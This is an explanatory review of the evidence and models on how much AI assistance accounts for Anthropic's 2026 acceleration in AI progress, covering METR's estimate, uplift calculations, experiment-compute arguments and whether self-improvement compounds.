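Models that Anthropic later added to the data also make a single step less likely. Mowshowitz notes that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7× to 1.9× once the newest internal models were included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to refit METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a separate slope afterwards. The later slope was still 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos. So the size of the training run may explain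 some of the apparent acceleration, but probably not all of it. Because the error bars are large, dprkay also thought the whole pattern could be noise.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, that Anthropic's acceleration might be the same speed-up OpenAI had earlier with reasoning models. The industry's pace doubled when those models arrived in 2024, but most of that increase came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again on top of the reasoning speed-up, the frontier should by now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once.

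METR's time horizons give this some support, because they were doubling no faster in November 2026 than in METR's January estimate for the period since 2024. But the task set changed in between, and long horizons are hard to measure. METR also attributes the start of Anthropic's speed-up largely to causes other than AI, but credits AI with the continued pace. OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, at a time when AI agents were not good enough to explain it, so a lasting speed-up doesn't by itself show that AI was responsible. METR's case for the 80% must therefore rest on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

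### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra asks what must have happened to researchers if METR is right. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute grows at the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If the total growth rate doubles and compute grows as before, efficiency has to supply the whole increase:

new efficiency growth ÷ old efficiency growth = 2 + (compute growth ÷ old efficiency growth)

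Efficiency must always grow more than twice as fast as before, and 3 times as fast if it used to grow at the same rate as compute. Cotra first estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, which gives each an exponent of 0.5. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour must increase by between 4× and 9×, the square of the increase in efficiency growth.

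Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. With Jones's equation, the required uplift becomes

u = m² × (S ÷ S₀)^(2β)

where m is how many times faster efficiency grows, S₀ is where efficiency would have been on the old trend, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose efficiency used to grow 3× a year and has grown 2.5 times as fast for six months. It is then 2.3 times as high as it would have been. If β is 0.3, the required uplift is about 10×, which is also Cotra's rough figure. If β is 0.65, the middle of the range in Kwa's simulation, the uplift has to be about 18×.

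A tenfold uplift in this sense is much more than ten times the staff would provide, since large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

### Reports of 12× and estimates nearer 2×

Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of about 12× in October. They answered informal Slack polls about the most capable internal model by reacting with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra finds the figure surprisingly close to her calculation.

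In May METR (2026) reviewed a survey from Anthropic's February risk report and found that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. In METR's 2025 experiment, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. Those developers had little experience with the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff, but the result shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

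Even if the answer of 12× is accurate, its effect on the company's overall progress is unclear. In April, when staff reported an uplift of about 4×, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. If the pace of progress scales as a power of uplift, that estimate implies that a 12× uplift would speed up progress by only 1.6×.

In July, METR (2026) published a lower estimate by Kwa, based on the amount of code Anthropic produces. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8×.

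The estimated acceleration barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If neither can replace the other, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. An eightfold increase in code output then implies that each hour of coding has become far more productive, which frees a lot of time for other work. If the two are easy substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so the same increase in output implies a smaller gain per hour.

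The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 lowers Kwa's result to 2.1×. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, which would lower the result further. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5×, and others at METR thought he was relying too heavily on a single measure. His estimate predates the October models and excludes help with non-coding tasks, so it does not contradict a higher figure for October.

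A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems by keeping the task fixed. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning models. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

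The pilot measured the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 and had no group working without AI. Fable 5's total uplift would be 10× only if Opus 4.6 already gave 5.6×. The pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, which is the type AI does best, so the gain on ordinary research might be smaller. But in October, employees had access to stronger models than Fable 5.

### Buying more experiments

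Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stays on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more experiments. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by K, each unit of experiment compute becomes more valuable because researchers have more ideas ready to test. A company that can get as much compute as it wants at a constant price keeps buying until it has K times as much. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of the increase and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, applies this split to METR's 80%. AI's share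 of the acceleration falls from 80% to 44%, extra experiment compute accounts for 36%, and the remaining 20% is still unexplained.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. Its interviews also fit Tadepalli's account. One researcher described trying ten ideas at once to see which worked, and another said that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute. Anthropic could probably afford the chips for more experiments. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year.

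Still, Tadepalli works out what a sensible company would have done, and has no published figure for what Anthropic did. His weakest assumption is that the price of compute is constant. Extra experiment compute must come from new chips, which may be scarce, or from chips that would otherwise train models or serve customers. If each additional unit costs more than the last, the company buys less and AI's share of the credit rises. According to Barlark, the cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute before AI's share returned to 80%. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with every doubling.

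AI's estimated contribution would also be larger if Anthropic had been slow to move compute into experiments. Tadepalli calculates that, for the 80% figure to hold, Anthropic would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He finds this hard to believe, because the company must constantly decide how to use its chips. The figure would also hold if labour had about 90% of the weight in the formula. But AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, and if spending reflects what each input contributes, labour's weight should be below 55%.

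METR may have credited AI with the extra experiments, since they were worth buying only because AI had produced more ideas to test. Both attributions can be right. Without AI, Anthropic would have lost most of the acceleration, including the part that came through compute. With AI but no extra chips for experiments, it would have lost nearly half of AI's contribution. The second case applies to a software intelligence explosion, in which the supply of chips is fixed.

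Tadepalli's argument also changes the result of Cotra's calculation. If experiment compute rises by the same factor as labour, the required uplift no longer has to be squared. In the six-month example with β at 0.3, it falls from about 10× to 3.2×, which is near Kwa's estimate and far below the 12× in the Slack polls. The polls then no longer independently support METR's conclusion, though it can still be correct.

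### AI's share of ordinary research

Measures of what AI can do on its own help distinguish assistance from automation. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has taken over its research. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and near-full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. But the last parts of research may be harder to hand over than the first, which would flatten the trend.

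OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) that its agents, working unaided in October, completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23% in March. The agents' success rate was 79% on monitoring training runs but only 25% on writing code that serves models.

These results are relevant to Naam's argument against an intelligence explosion, which is based partly on the gap between benchmarks and real work. Self-improvement depends on the research that AI can do inside a company, and he found that horizons there are far shorter than benchmark trends imply. He also converted the Mythos score to the public ECI scale and got a less impressive jump, although at least one other model's score on his chart did not match its published value.

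OpenAI's data support him on the level of ability. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of between two and three hours. On METR's tasks, the best models reached a horizon of a working week, which is roughly 16 times as long.

The growth rate supports him less. Suppose a model that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour ones. A rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of a fixed length then means the horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months, doubling every four months, which is close to the 3.6 months on METR's tasks. Naam found slower growth at 80% reliability between June and October, so the result may depend on the period and the reliability required. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the increase understates progress if they give agents harder work as the models improve, and overstates it if they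 have learned to pick tasks that suit AI.

If horizons on real research are 33 times shorter, as Naam found at OpenAI, but grow just as quickly, they lag by about five doublings, or a year and a half. That lag would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent one. The objection would be stronger if horizons on real research kept growing more slowly, because the lag would then get longer every year.

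METR's finding is harder for Naam to explain away, since it concerns how fast Anthropic's models improved and does not assume that AI could do any particular research task. But AECI is made from benchmarks, so he could reply that improvement has sped up mainly on the sort of task benchmarks contain. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised when METR's November tests found models weak at open-ended work. It is still unknown whether the acceleration extends to that work.

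### Why doubled speed may not compound

As METR pointed out in July, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI's capabilities to its own development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to sustain acceleration. The assessment of Anthropic is good evidence that such feedback exists, but it provides little evidence of whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration.

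Suppose a new tool makes every researcher ten times as fast and then never improves. Suppose also that labour and experiment compute matter equally, compute stays on its old path, β is 0.3, and efficiency previously grew 3× a year. Efficiency at first grows 3.2 times as fast as before. As the easier ideas run out, this speed-up falls to 2 after one year and 1.3 after three, and it keeps falling towards 1. It averages about 2.4 over the first year, which is within the range that Cotra infers for Anthropic. A single large improvement in tools would therefore produce a year of doubled progress without any compounding.

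Acceleration continues only if uplift keeps rising by larger and larger amounts. The table assumes that compute and efficiency grew equally fast before the speed-up, that training compute continues on its previous trend, and that ideas do not get harder to find.

| Pace of overall progress | Efficiency growth needed | Labour needed if experiment compute stays on trend | Labour needed if experiment compute rises equally |
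|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3× | 9× | 3× |
| 4× | 7× | 49× | 7× |
| 8× | 15× | 225× | 15× |

If compute follows a fixed path, doubling the pace of progress a second time takes more than five times as much labour as the first doubling. Accounting for ideas getting harder to find would raise all of these figures.

Uplift might grow that fast. Staff-reported uplift rose from about 4× in April to 12× in October, and at that rate going from 9× to 49× would take around nine months. But growth in code output per person at Anthropic has slowed. Output was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, so the quarterly increase fell from 2.3-fold to 1.4-fold. Neither series measures research output well enough to show which trend is right.

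The loop also completes few rounds in a year, partly because researchers need time to learn how to use a better model. dprkay suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5× for much of 2026 and reached 2× only recently, which would mean it was still accelerating. The data cover so few models, with such large errors, that this pattern fits about as well as a single change of slope.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That removes some reasons to expect a slowdown, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't check whether the same holds for later years. Recent forecasts have also underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had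 predicted a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year.

METR could test for compounding more directly by repeating its fixed-task experiment with each new generation of models. If each generation gave users a larger percentage gain over the previous one, and generations did not take longer to arrive, the growth rate of uplift would be rising. If the percentage gain stayed constant and models arrived at regular intervals, uplift would grow exponentially at a steady rate. Whether that was enough to keep overall progress accelerating would depend on how quickly ideas were getting harder to find.
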